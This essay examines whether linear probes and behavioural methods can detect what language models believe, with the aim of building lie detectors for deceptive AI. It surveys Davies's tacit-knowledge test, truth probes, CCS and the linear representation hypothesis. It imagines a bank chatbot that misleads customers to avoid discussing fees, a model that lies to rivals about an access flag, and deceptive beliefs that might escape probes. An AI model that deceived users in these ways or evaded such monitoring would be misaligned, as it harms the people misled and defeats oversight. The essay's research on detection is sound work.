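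Spitzer defends calling these tacit states representations. She adopts the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, on which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because that isn't smoke's function. Spitzer says the calculator's circuits meet both conditions because they contain information about how to do arithmetic and engineers designed them for it.

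Spitzer seems right about the function but less convincing about the information. In Dretske's account, roughly, a state carries information about a property if instances of the property reliably cause the state. The calculator's circuits stay the same whatever sum someone enters, so they don't carry information in this sense. Spitzer instead uses "information" in its everyday sense, but then it's unclear what having information about how to add involves beyond being able to add.

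Dennett and Cummins can agree on everything that happens inside the chess machine and still disagree about what it believes. Smith and colleagues follow Dennett, holding that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. On this view, an explicit representation might be sufficient for a belief but isn't necessary, whereas the representational view they reject holds that it is both. The designer's remark about the queen is therefore true on Dennett's view if it predicts the program's play well, but false on Cummins's. Developers who want a lie detector don't need to settle this, because both philosophers accept that attributing beliefs to a system can help predict its behaviour even when nothing in the system represents the content of those beliefs.

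### Davies's test: one cause for a whole pattern

A system's behaviour usually fits more than one rule. Suppose a network correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. If several sets of rules describe what speakers say equally well, and speakers don't explicitly represent any of these rules, what makes it true that one set guides their speech?

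In 1990, Martin Davies proposed that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if a single structure inside it causes the whole pattern of behaviour that the rule describes, a condition he calls causal systematicity. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies his account to language models.

Budding illustrates tacit knowledge with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin". It answers "Paris" whenever the sentence is about the Eiffel Tower, whatever the wording. If one mechanism produces all these answers, the network tacitly knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If it has memorised each sentence separately, it doesn't, even though it gives the same answers. A researcher can test which is true by altering the network's internals. Changing a shared mechanism should change all the answers about the Eiffel Tower but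 none about the Brandenburg Gate. If the network has memorised the sentences, changing one stored pair of sentence and answer should affect only that answer.

This test distinguishes between versions of the chess program that the designer's remark fits equally well. In the version with a queen instruction, deleting one line would stop the early queen moves and directly affect little else, so the program has tacit knowledge of the rule. The version whose opponents draw out its queen lacks that knowledge. A programmer could keep its queen at home by changing its tactics for the centre, but that would also change much of its other play.

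Davies also required that the system's inputs and outputs have meanings, as words do, and that inputs with similar meanings share some physical property that sends them to the same mechanism. He thought neural networks with distributed representations, which spread each item over many units, failed this last condition. The word "coffee" produces somewhat different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and the two patterns need not share any part.

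Budding relaxes the condition. Language models assign similar vectors to words with similar meanings, and she argues that this closeness is enough for the network to process two inputs in the same way. But closeness can't be enough on its own, because the vectors for two famous landmarks may also be close, and the network has to give different answers about them. Her case therefore depends mainly on the results of researchers' interventions.

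For this she relies on experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They edited weights in one part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city, then checked whether the change carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts alone. The change mostly did both, as Davies's account predicts for a structure that causes a whole pattern of answers.

Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or changed unrelated facts, and her main evidence concerns GPT-J, an early language model. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits where Meng's method had located the fact. The edited answers still change together, so this finding isn't evidence that the model memorised each sentence separately. But it does make it doubtful that researchers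 have found the structure responsible, which may extend over several layers.

A probe may be able to detect tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Budding points out that knowledge can be tacit merely because an observer needs special tools to find it, and a probe could be one of those tools. Knowledge would be tacit in a deeper sense if nobody could describe the relevant structure in meaningful terms, even in principle, and only then would a researcher have nothing to label. In the editing experiments, the edited part of the network seems to respond to a landmark's name by adding information about the landmark to the activations. A fact that is tacit in the weights can therefore become decodable when the model uses it. A rule about how to act might not become decodable, because a network can apply the rule without producing a description of it.

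### Does every feature have its own direction?

Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for something a network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in Arabic. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the activations, and the coefficients of a linear probe define one. The further an activation vector extends along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

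Smith distinguishes a weak version of this hypothesis, that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all or nearly all of them that way. He thinks there is now considerable evidence for the weak version, but that it does little to support the strong one, because researchers who look for directions will naturally find the features that are represented as directions.

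Some plans in AI safety seem to depend on the strong version. One is to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous, which wouldn't work if some dangerous behaviour had no feature of its own. Researchers at Anthropic extracted features from a model using a dictionary of 34 million directions, and speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features. Smith thinks a key reason for such claims is that models can recall facts for which nobody has found a feature. But this doesn't show that features are missing from the list unless a model needs a direction for everything it knows.

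Even if the strong version were true, researchers might not be able to label every direction. Smith gives the example of a program that uses a counter to repeat a step a set number of times. The counter has a clear role in the computation but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so someone who studied it in isolation would struggle to say what it meant.

If the strong hypothesis covers the propositions that describe a model's skills, it contradicts premise 2. But refuting the hypothesis wouldn't establish premise 2, since the model could encode those propositions non-linearly.

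### How a mental description can relate to a mechanism

When we call a model deceptive, we describe it in terms of beliefs and intentions. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, call this the intentional level and contrast it with the algorithmic level, which concerns how a system computes its outputs. They think that researchers who look inside models, and so work at the algorithmic level, have paid too little attention to how their findings relate to the intentional level.

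Mental states would be easier to detect if each corresponded to a single variable. Refusal seems to correspond roughly to one, because researchers have found a direction in some models that reliably triggers a refusal to answer. They can tell whether such a model has decided to refuse by reading the value of that variable.

A mental state might instead combine simpler states, each with its own variable. Angelou and Smith suspect that strategic deception is like this, and they propose studying components such as the ability to model the user. Researchers would then need several probes and an account of how the components combine. A single probe trained on deception as a whole might respond only to the model's representation of what the user believes, which an honest model would also need.

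A model might also represent the same fact in several slightly different ways and use one or another depending on how a question is worded. A probe fitted to one wording could miss the fact when the model used a different representation. Disabling one representation might also have no visible effect if the model used another instead.

The most difficult possibility is that the mental description has no compact match in the mechanism. Angelou and Smith compare this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid, although they are not part of the rule and no cell represents one. Angelou and Smith also borrow Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. Searching a model for the part that corresponds to deception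 might be the same mistake.

However, the glider is not the best example of the challenge to belief probes. It always consists of five live cells in one of a few arrangements, so a suitable classifier that could see the grid would easily detect it. A better example would be a pattern that appears across many separate decisions that share no variable.

### A program that keeps making discovered attacks

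Smith and colleagues give such an example from chess. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece to open a line of attack for another piece behind it. Suppose White's bishop stands between White's rook and Black's queen. The bishop moves and gives check. Black has to deal with the check, and then the rook takes the queen.

A program can find this move by trying each of its legal moves, each reply to that move and each of its own answers to the reply. It then counts the material, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook and three for a bishop or knight, and assumes that Black will choose its best reply. If no reply to the check saves the queen or lets Black recapture the rook, the check scores +9. Moving the bishop without giving check scores 0 because the queen escapes, so the program gives check.

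In another game, a knight moves off a diagonal and gives check, and the bishop behind it wins a rook. The same procedure gives this move a score of +5. A commentator would call both moves discovered attacks. The program has variables for the positions of the pieces, the moves it is considering and their scores, but none for "discovered attack". An opponent who noticed that it often made such attacks could still use this pattern to predict its play.

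The search causes both moves, but it also produces the program's forks, pins and all its other moves. Disabling it would therefore stop the program from playing at all, not just from making discovered attacks. By Davies's test, the program has no tacit knowledge of a rule about discovered attacks. Dennett could still say that it represents such a rule tacitly, because his notion requires only the right disposition.

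A classifier could still detect the pattern if it could read the sequence of moves the program had settled on. It could check whether the capturing piece had been standing behind the piece that moved first. But the classifier, not the program, would then be recognising the pattern, and it could do the same from a written record of the game. Looking inside the program would at best let a researcher see the pattern coming a move or two earlier.

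Smith and colleagues also consider a machine that stores a response to every possible question. People might classify some of its responses as strategic deception, but nothing inside the machine would distinguish those responses from the rest. Nobody could build such a machine, because storing every possible input and output of even an old model such as GPT-3 would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The chess program shows that a compact and practical mechanism can also lack a variable for what it regularly does.

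Smith and colleagues don't think it very plausible that language models contain this exact mechanism. They suggest that a model that reasoned in activations instead of text might have something in common with it, but note that there is little evidence about such models. The example shows only that skilled behaviour can arise this way.

### Does flexible behaviour need reusable variables?

There is a good argument that a flexible system must have reusable internal variables. Suppose the best way to mislead someone depends on twenty yes-or-no facts about her, such as whether she knows the speaker's ex-boyfriend. These facts can combine in 1,048,576 ways. A model with a separate reflex for each combination would have to learn that many reflexes, whereas twenty variables could represent any listener. Angelou and Smith also hold that strategic deception requires a model's behaviour to depend on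 its beliefs about what others think, so a model without any information about its listener's beliefs couldn't deceive strategically.

A commenter on Smith's essay gives a reason to expect these variables to be directions. A network that combines several pieces of information can keep them apart by giving each its own region of activation space. If it also makes a decision based on them, there is a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the options. Smith replies that this is an empirical question, and that the main reason to believe in linear representations is that researchers have found so many of them.

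The argument is much stronger for facts about the situation than for the strategy. The chess program reuses its variables for pieces and scores on every move, which makes it flexible enough to find discovered attacks in new positions. It doesn't need a separate variable for discovered attacks unless another part of the system has to use that information, for example to explain its moves or to play more discovered attacks against opponents who tend to overlook them.

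A model that misleads people might need to keep track of its strategy for similar reasons. It might have to drop a tactic when a listener becomes suspicious, or keep its replies consistent with an earlier evasion. But it might also manage this by working out each reply afresh from the text of the conversation so far.

Angelou and Smith ask what evidence would suggest that a representation is tacit, and leave the question open. Davies's test suggests an experiment for the chess case. Researchers could fit a probe to discovered attacks in which a bishop uncovers a rook, test it on attacks in which a knight uncovers a bishop, and then change the activations along the direction the probe found. If the system has a reusable variable for discovered attacks, the probe should work on the new cases, and the change should make all types of discovered attack more or less frequent without affecting forks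 and pins. If the attacks come from a general search, the probe should do no better than a classifier that sees only the board and the moves, and the change should either affect a few cases or disrupt the program's play as a whole.

Researchers could run the same experiment on a language model, using misleading replies about different topics and to different listeners. If one intervention made all the replies more candid and left the model's other abilities intact, this would be strong evidence for a shared variable. It wouldn't show whether the variable stood for deception or for something that accompanies it, such as a tendency to avoid a subject.

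A negative result would be harder to interpret. Redundant copies of a representation could hide the effect of an intervention, or the researchers might have looked in the wrong place. Another commenter on Smith's essay notes that current techniques can't tell whether a feature has no direction or has one that people can't interpret. The chess program's programmers know it has no variable for discovered attacks because they wrote the code. Nobody writes a language model's weights by hand, so to show convincingly that its skill is tacit, researchers would have to explain how it produces the behaviour without such a variable, as the program's search accounts for its discovered attacks.

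## What would show that a probe has found a belief?

A successful probe can be as hard to interpret as a failed one. If it separates a model's activations for true statements from those for false ones, it may have found what the model believes, or only something that correlates with truth in the researcher's examples. The earliest truth probes for language models had this problem.

### The first truth probes

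In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 simple statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, about half of them true. They fed the statements to OPT 6.7b, a language model from Facebook, and trained small neural networks as probes to classify each statement as true or false from the model's activations. They trained each probe on five of the topics and tested it on the sixth to check that it had found something more general than facts about one subject, and the probes did fairly well.

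In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. Their probes classified between 69% and 97% of the statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer. Accuracy was highest for statements about capitals, which overlapped heavily with the training statements about cities.

They then tried negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes had classified 81% to 83% of the original scientific facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, so its accuracy would be about 18%. The probes did better than that, so they responded to negation, but not nearly enough.

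Training new probes on more data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added the un-negated version of every test statement to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies, which gave examples of negation reversing a label. The new probes still classified only 53% to 60% of the negated scientific facts correctly.

### A probe that needs no labels

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a different method in 2022, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which doesn't require anyone to label statements as true or false. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probe gives the two statements scores between 0 and 1, p⁺ and p⁻, and training adjusts it to minimise the sum of two quantities, averaged over all pairs:

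consistency loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)²

confidence loss = (min{p⁺, p⁻})²

The consistency loss is zero when the scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by giving every statement a score of 0.5, but its confidence loss would then be 0.25. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 reduce the confidence loss to 0.0001 and keep the consistency loss at zero. Training favours such extreme scores even if the model is unsure, so CCS could at best reveal what a model believes, not how strongly.

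The probe could also take a shortcut by giving a high score to every statement without a "not" and a low score to every statement with one. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues rescaled each group's activations separately so that both groups had the same average and spread. They reported accuracies that were often above 80% and slightly better than those of the models' own answers. This suggested that a probe could sometimes recover a truth that was missing from the model's own answer. Accuracy was only 62% on GPT-J, the one model they tested with the decoder-only design of today's chatbots.

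When Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to LLaMA 30b, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Accuracy can't fall below 50%, because the losses don't determine which end of the scale means "true" and researchers can reverse the scale if the probe does worse than that. The losses were close to zero, so the training itself had worked. At one layer, however, the probe sorted statements by negation despite the rescaling, giving statements without a negation an average score of 0.99 and negated statements an average of 0.01.

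### Properties that accompany truth

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better rescaling or more varied training data might fix these particular failures. Their main, more general objection is that a truth probe may learn to detect a property that accompanies truth in its training data instead of truth itself. Similarly, an image classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal, and then classify a cow on sand as a camel.

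It is hard to find statements that separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and these also tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say in public. Even careful labels can favour the wrong property. Azaria and Mitchell's collection of scientific facts included the claim that humans have five senses, which many people believe but isn't clearly true. If researchers label it as true, a probe that tracks common belief will do better on it than a probe that tracks truth.

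CCS doesn't use labels, but the same objection applies to it. Suppose a probe detects whether most people believe a statement. Most people believe "The earth is not flat" and don't believe "The earth is flat", so the probe can score the first near 1 and the second near 0. Its losses on such pairs will be as low as those of a probe that detects truth. This matters for lie detection because a model might know something that few people believe, and a probe that tracked common belief would then give the wrong reading.

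A probe could track truth perfectly without tracking the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. She can make accurate forecasts by reversing his predictions, but her forecasts aren't his beliefs, since he buys stocks based on his own predictions. Training a probe likewise selects for accurate answers, however the probe extracts them from the activations. Whether those answers are the model's beliefs depends on how the model uses the information.

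### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before researchers treat it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Researchers can test this as Azaria and Mitchell did, by testing the probe on topics left out of its training. They can also include questions that no model could answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, to check that the probe doesn't read out a confident belief. But they can't test accuracy on open questions, such as whether Keynesian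 economics is broadly correct, although these are often the questions where they would most like to know what a model believes.

Researchers can test whether a probe's scores are coherent even when they don't know the truth. The scores for "the number of stars is even" and "the number of stars is odd" should add up to about 1. A statement that joins two claims with "and" shouldn't score higher than either claim alone, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup".

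Uniformity requires the same probe to work across subjects. A researcher could test this by fitting a probe to statements about cities and applying it unchanged to statements about numbers, or by fitting a separate probe to each subject and measuring the angle between the two directions. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that the direction for truth sometimes differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity. They consider uniformity a practical condition, which a model could still meet if the location of truth changed predictably. For example, researchers might have to probe later layers for more complex statements.

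The condition of use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text, in the way an agent relies on a belief. Researchers test this by changing the activations. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If a researcher pushes its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the model was using a belief about umbrellas.

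Beliefs are hard to test for because they affect behaviour only in combination with goals. True beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform people or to deceive them. Suppose a model believes that Turin is in Italy but tells a user that it is in Norway to mislead him. If a researcher makes the model believe that Turin isn't in Italy, the model might then say that Turin is in Italy, telling the truth by accident as Sartre's prisoner did. If a direction encoded only what the model was about to assert, pushing "Turin is in Italy" towards falsity would make the model no more likely to say it. Models known to be lying could therefore help researchers distinguish beliefs from planned assertions.

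None of the conditions is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell selected their probes for accuracy, and Burns and colleagues selected theirs for a form of coherence, but both kinds failed on LLaMA 30b. A representation can also be useful to a model without being a belief. If a researcher changes a model's representation of the word "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are", but the representation concerns grammar, not what the model takes to be true.

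### Do language models meet the conditions?

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions on decoder-only models. They fitted linear probes to the residual stream and to individual attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention.

Large models strongly met the accuracy condition. To test use, Mendozza and Søgaard steered the models, adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while a model ran. This reliably changed what the models did next. Probes trained on diverse data found directions for truth that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. They assessed it with calibrated probes, whose scores are meant to work as probabilities, and by applying probes to datasets they had not been trained on. The results for attention heads were particularly encouraging.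 Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes towards propositions on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what typically causes it and what it causes.

These results are much better than the first probes' results, and they make it reasonable to say that some probes find something belief-like. But moderate coherence is still a problem for lie detection. If a probe gives different readings for two wordings of the same statement, a developer won't know which reading to compare with the model's reply. The uniformity result also depends on diverse training data, so a probe fitted to a narrow set of statements may still fail on others. Premise 2 is about propositions that describe a skill, not simple facts such as where Turin is.

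Other experiments show why researchers shouldn't assume that a model uses the information a probe decodes. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) derives six directions from probes and finds that steering along most of them changes a model's behaviour as predicted. The exception is the audience's expertise, which a probe can decode, but steering along its direction doesn't have the predicted effect. Researchers might use a probe for expertise to look for deception, since a model that misled people skilfully would probably have to adapt to how much they know. In this case, though, the probe would have detected information that apparently didn't affect the model's replies.

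However, a model may use the information even if steering fails. In a study of syntax, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), adding a probe's direction to the activations had no effect on behaviour at any strength. Activation patching, which replaces the activations for one input with those for another, did affect it at particular layers. The model may have been using information at those layers that the probe's direction didn't capture.

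*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a more complete failure in a small model, OLMo-2-1B. The researchers gave models sequences of symbols from a process with hidden states. An ideal observer could use the symbols to work out how likely each hidden state was, and a linear probe could decode these probabilities from OLMo's activations. Yet interventions failed even when the researchers replaced the whole activation vector. Patching the whole vector is a useful second test when steering fails, because it doesn't depend on the probe having found exactly the right direction.

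### Can a model believe something that no probe can find?

Herrmann and Levinstein look for internal representations because they doubt that researchers can infer a language model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. They acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require such representations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses "representationalism" for the view that belief requires internal representations. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and thinks no more about it until a few days later, when he tells his daughter while they watch a video about molluscs. Representationalists say he stored a representation of the fact and then retrieved it. Like Cummins, they require that the system can use the representation in reasoning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought such representations were sentences in an internal language of thought. Others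 compare them to maps, on which moving a mountain changes its distance from everything else at once. A probe might decode "the mountain is north of the river" from either format.

Dennett requires only that attributing a belief helps to predict behaviour. He is an interpretationist, as was Donald Davidson. If Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on food, an observer who assumes she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to be safe can predict much of what she will do next. The *Belief* entry supports this view with the example of Rudolfo, an alien who lands on Earth and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head.

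Suppose a bank's chatbot keeps customers from asking about fees. It tells one customer about a prize draw, asks another about her holiday plans, and gives a third a long and accurate answer about interest rates. An observer can predict its replies to new customers by assuming that it wants to keep their business and believes that people who hear about the fees will leave. If these predictions are accurate enough, the chatbot has that belief on Dennett's view. But it might produce each reply through a general process, as the chess program finds its discovered attacks, without any internal state that stands for the proposition about fees. A probe for that proposition would then find nothing, however well its designers chose the layer, the labels and the type of classifier. A representationalist would say that this result was correct, because the chatbot had no such belief.

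Not every belief can escape a probe. When a model is about to answer "yes" to "Is Turin in Italy?", its last layer must encode that answer, because the model computes its next word from that layer. The beliefs that might escape are those that show up only as a pattern across many replies.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) base an experiment on interpretationism, without using probes. They gave models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities and decisions such as whether to test the patient.

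They assume that behind all 16 outputs lies a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. Some prompts tell the model to act only if the probability exceeds a threshold τ. In one version of their analysis, the chance that the model acts is given by

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where the logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α and β are constants fitted to the model's responses. If z is 0.6, τ is one third, α is 0 and β is 2, the model acts with a probability of 0.9. A larger β would make it follow the threshold more strictly.

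Smolin and Wilder estimated z from a model's stated probabilities to predict its decisions, and from its decisions to predict its stated probabilities. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outputs correctly 80% to 95% of the time, on a measure that generalises the AUROC. Less capable models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference. The predictions for the most capable models also remained accurate for a new subject and a new way of describing the decision.

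This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models is useful, at least for yes-or-no questions like these. But a model that lied consistently could fool the method. If it pretended throughout that a patient was healthy, its 16 outputs would fit together well, and z would measure the pretended belief. An interpretationist can reply that the real belief would have to affect the model's behaviour somewhere. Smith and colleagues point out that this is harder to check in a chatbot than in a person or an animal, because a chatbot's only actions are statements. Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they can guess what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, they may be unsure of both its beliefs and its goals.

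Looking inside the model could help with this problem, but behaviour would still matter. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the usual method as picking a candidate internal state and checking whether it does what a belief or an intention is supposed to do. It argues that interpretability also needs behavioural evidence. The use condition already requires some, since a researcher who changes an activation has to see how the model's output changes.

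### Chalmers's case for logging thoughts

Chalmers makes the fullest case for reading out a model's attitudes. He proposes the long-term goal of thought logging, which means building a system that records another AI system's most important attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then the judgement, with a confidence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

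Chalmers doesn't think this requires settling whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat arguably represents the temperature and has the goal of reaching a different temperature, though few people would say it has beliefs and desires. Chalmers calls such states generalised propositional attitudes. Someone who knew every step of a model's computation might predict its behaviour without referring to such states, but would have trouble understanding the step-by-step explanation and might miss patterns that hold across many different computations.

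Chalmers is hopeful partly because philosophers already have incomplete theories of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Most of these rely on the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. Researchers can test for the information with probes and for its use with interventions. In an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, a probe on a network trained to play the board game Othello could decode which squares held black or white tiles. When the researchers changed the activations so that a black tile became white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers thinks this makes a much stronger case for a propositional attitude than the probe's accuracy alone.

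He also says current probes are far from a thought log. Researchers usually have to choose a proposition in advance and know when it is true, so a standard probe can't find a proposition nobody has thought of. Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly overcame this in 2024 with probes that decode names and countries separately and then determine which belong together, producing propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But their method covers only a fixed set of relations.

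Probes also tend to detect belief-like states, and it is unclear how to extend them to goals. This would seriously limit a lie detector, because an honest model and a deceptive one may encode the same facts about what a customer believes and differ only in their goals.

Smith and colleagues raise the further difficulty that a log that had to choose one sentence for a belief could be more precise than the belief. If someone says he left his keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether he believes that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or merely somewhere in the house. Chalmers allows for attitudes that no existing sentence expresses and suggests that researchers may need new notation for them. New notation wouldn't help with the bank's chatbot if no internal state stood for its belief about fees, although a log that also drew on the chatbot's behaviour could still include that belief.

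### A readable fact that doesn't govern behaviour

Even when a probe finds a proposition, the model may not act on it. An experiment on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B used 3,369 questions, of which 1,031 had no knowable answer, for instance because they asked for a prediction or contained a contradiction. By layer 15 of 32, a linear probe could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on the two types, so the larger number of answerable questions doesn't inflate it.

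The model nevertheless declined to answer only 24% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to what the probe could detect. Among the unanswerable questions, the activations were on average slightly further in the "unanswerable" direction when the model answered than when it declined.

This gap may arise because the model represents a question as unanswerable but answers anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded it for answering. Or the probe may have found something that merely accompanies answerability, such as a difference in style, since the answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets and the unanswerable ones were assembled specially for the collection. The labels for the model's behaviour are also uncertain, because a smaller language model classified which replies were refusals and the experimenters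 checked only 15 of its classifications by hand.

The experiment measured the probe's accuracy but didn't test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers could push the activations for unanswerable questions further in the "unanswerable" direction and see whether the model declined more often. If it did, that would show that the information affects the model's behaviour, though normally too weakly to stop it from answering. If neither this nor patching had any effect, the probe would have found information that is in the activations but doesn't affect whether the model answers.

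## If a linear probe finds nothing, is nothing there?

A linear probe's failure can support premise 2 only if researchers first rule out that the model encodes the proposition non-linearly and that they fitted the probe to the wrong label. Both problems can arise in a very simple game.

### Who is asking?

Suppose a model knows whether an access flag is 1 or 0. It tells allies the true value and rivals the opposite one. An eavesdropper can work out the flag if she knows both the answer and who asked, but neither helps on its own.

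In the table, s stands for the asker (1 for an ally, −1 for a rival) and a stands for the answer (1 for "1", −1 for "0").

| Asker | s | Answer | a | s × a | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | "1" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 1 | "0" | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rival | −1 | "1" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rival | −1 | "0" | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The flag is 0 when exactly one of s and a is −1, a pattern called an exclusive-or. As in the earlier example with two activations, no linear probe that uses only s and a can separate the two values of the flag. If the four cases are equally common, such a probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 whatever its weights. Its accuracy can still reach 75%, because it can get three of the four cases right, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy might think it had partly detected the flag.

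If the product s × a is added as a third coordinate, a linear probe that puts all its weight on that coordinate is always right. A network can easily compute the product, because |s + a| is 2 when the two numbers match and 0 when they differ, so |s + a| − 1 equals s × a. Two units that replace negative numbers with zero are enough to compute the absolute value. A linear probe could therefore fail at one layer and succeed at the next.

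Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, prove something similar for a one-layer toy transformer that reads a subject followed by an attribute, such as a country and its capital. The subject and the attribute contribute separately to the activation vector, and their contributions are added. "France, Paris" and "Germany, Berlin" are true, while "France, Berlin" and "Germany, Paris" are false. Both sets contain the same four names, so any weighted sum of the vector's entries has the same total over the two true pairs as over the two false pairs, and can't separate them.

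The transformer then normalises the vector, dividing it by its length. With the weights the toy model tends to learn, the contributions partly cancel when the attribute is correct, so true pairs have shorter vectors. Suppose one component is 1 for every pair. If a true pair's vector has length 2 and a false pair's has length 3, normalisation changes this component to 1/2 for the true pair and 1/3 for the false one. A linear probe can therefore distinguish true pairs from false ones after normalisation, but not before it.

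### Features that aren't single directions

Representing some features in real language models also takes more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circle to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

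A linear probe can still read a lot from a circle. A straight line can separate Monday from the other six days, or any run of consecutive days from the rest. But it can't separate Monday and Thursday from the other days, because the line joining them crosses the line joining Tuesday and Saturday. If a town collected its rubbish on Mondays and Thursdays, a linear probe for collection days would fail on the circle alone. Two linear probes, one for each coordinate, would recover the day, and therefore whether it is a collection day. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this broader sense.

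The circle may be even simpler than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude that Llama-3.1-8B has seven separate states, one for each day, which happen to lie in a circle. When they pushed the model's activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, its behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. Mentioning a time of day moved the activations at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

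Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state, are a harder case. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. They then looked for a separate set of directions for each position in the sequence, and tested each set by swapping in its value from another sequence. In the smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, the swaps almost never had the right effect, even though these networks repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly.

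The small networks instead stored each position at a different scale, much as the number 3.7 stores two digits. To read the 7, you first have to subtract the 3, and no threshold on the whole number will show whether the second digit is large. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. Interventions based on this account worked 83% and 87% of the time in the two smallest networks. In the largest network, with 1,024 units, the linear swaps always worked, so the networks seem to have used the non-linear code when they were short of space. Language models have thousands of activations at each layer, but they also have to store much more than nine symbols.

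### How common is non-linear encoding?

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list eleven studies with examples of linear representations and six with counterexamples, such as spirals for numbers and for the periodic table. These counts don't show how common each kind of representation is, because researchers chose which features to study, usually with linear tools. Lee and colleagues also argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis almost certainly false for transformers, but finds plenty of evidence that directions approximate some features well.

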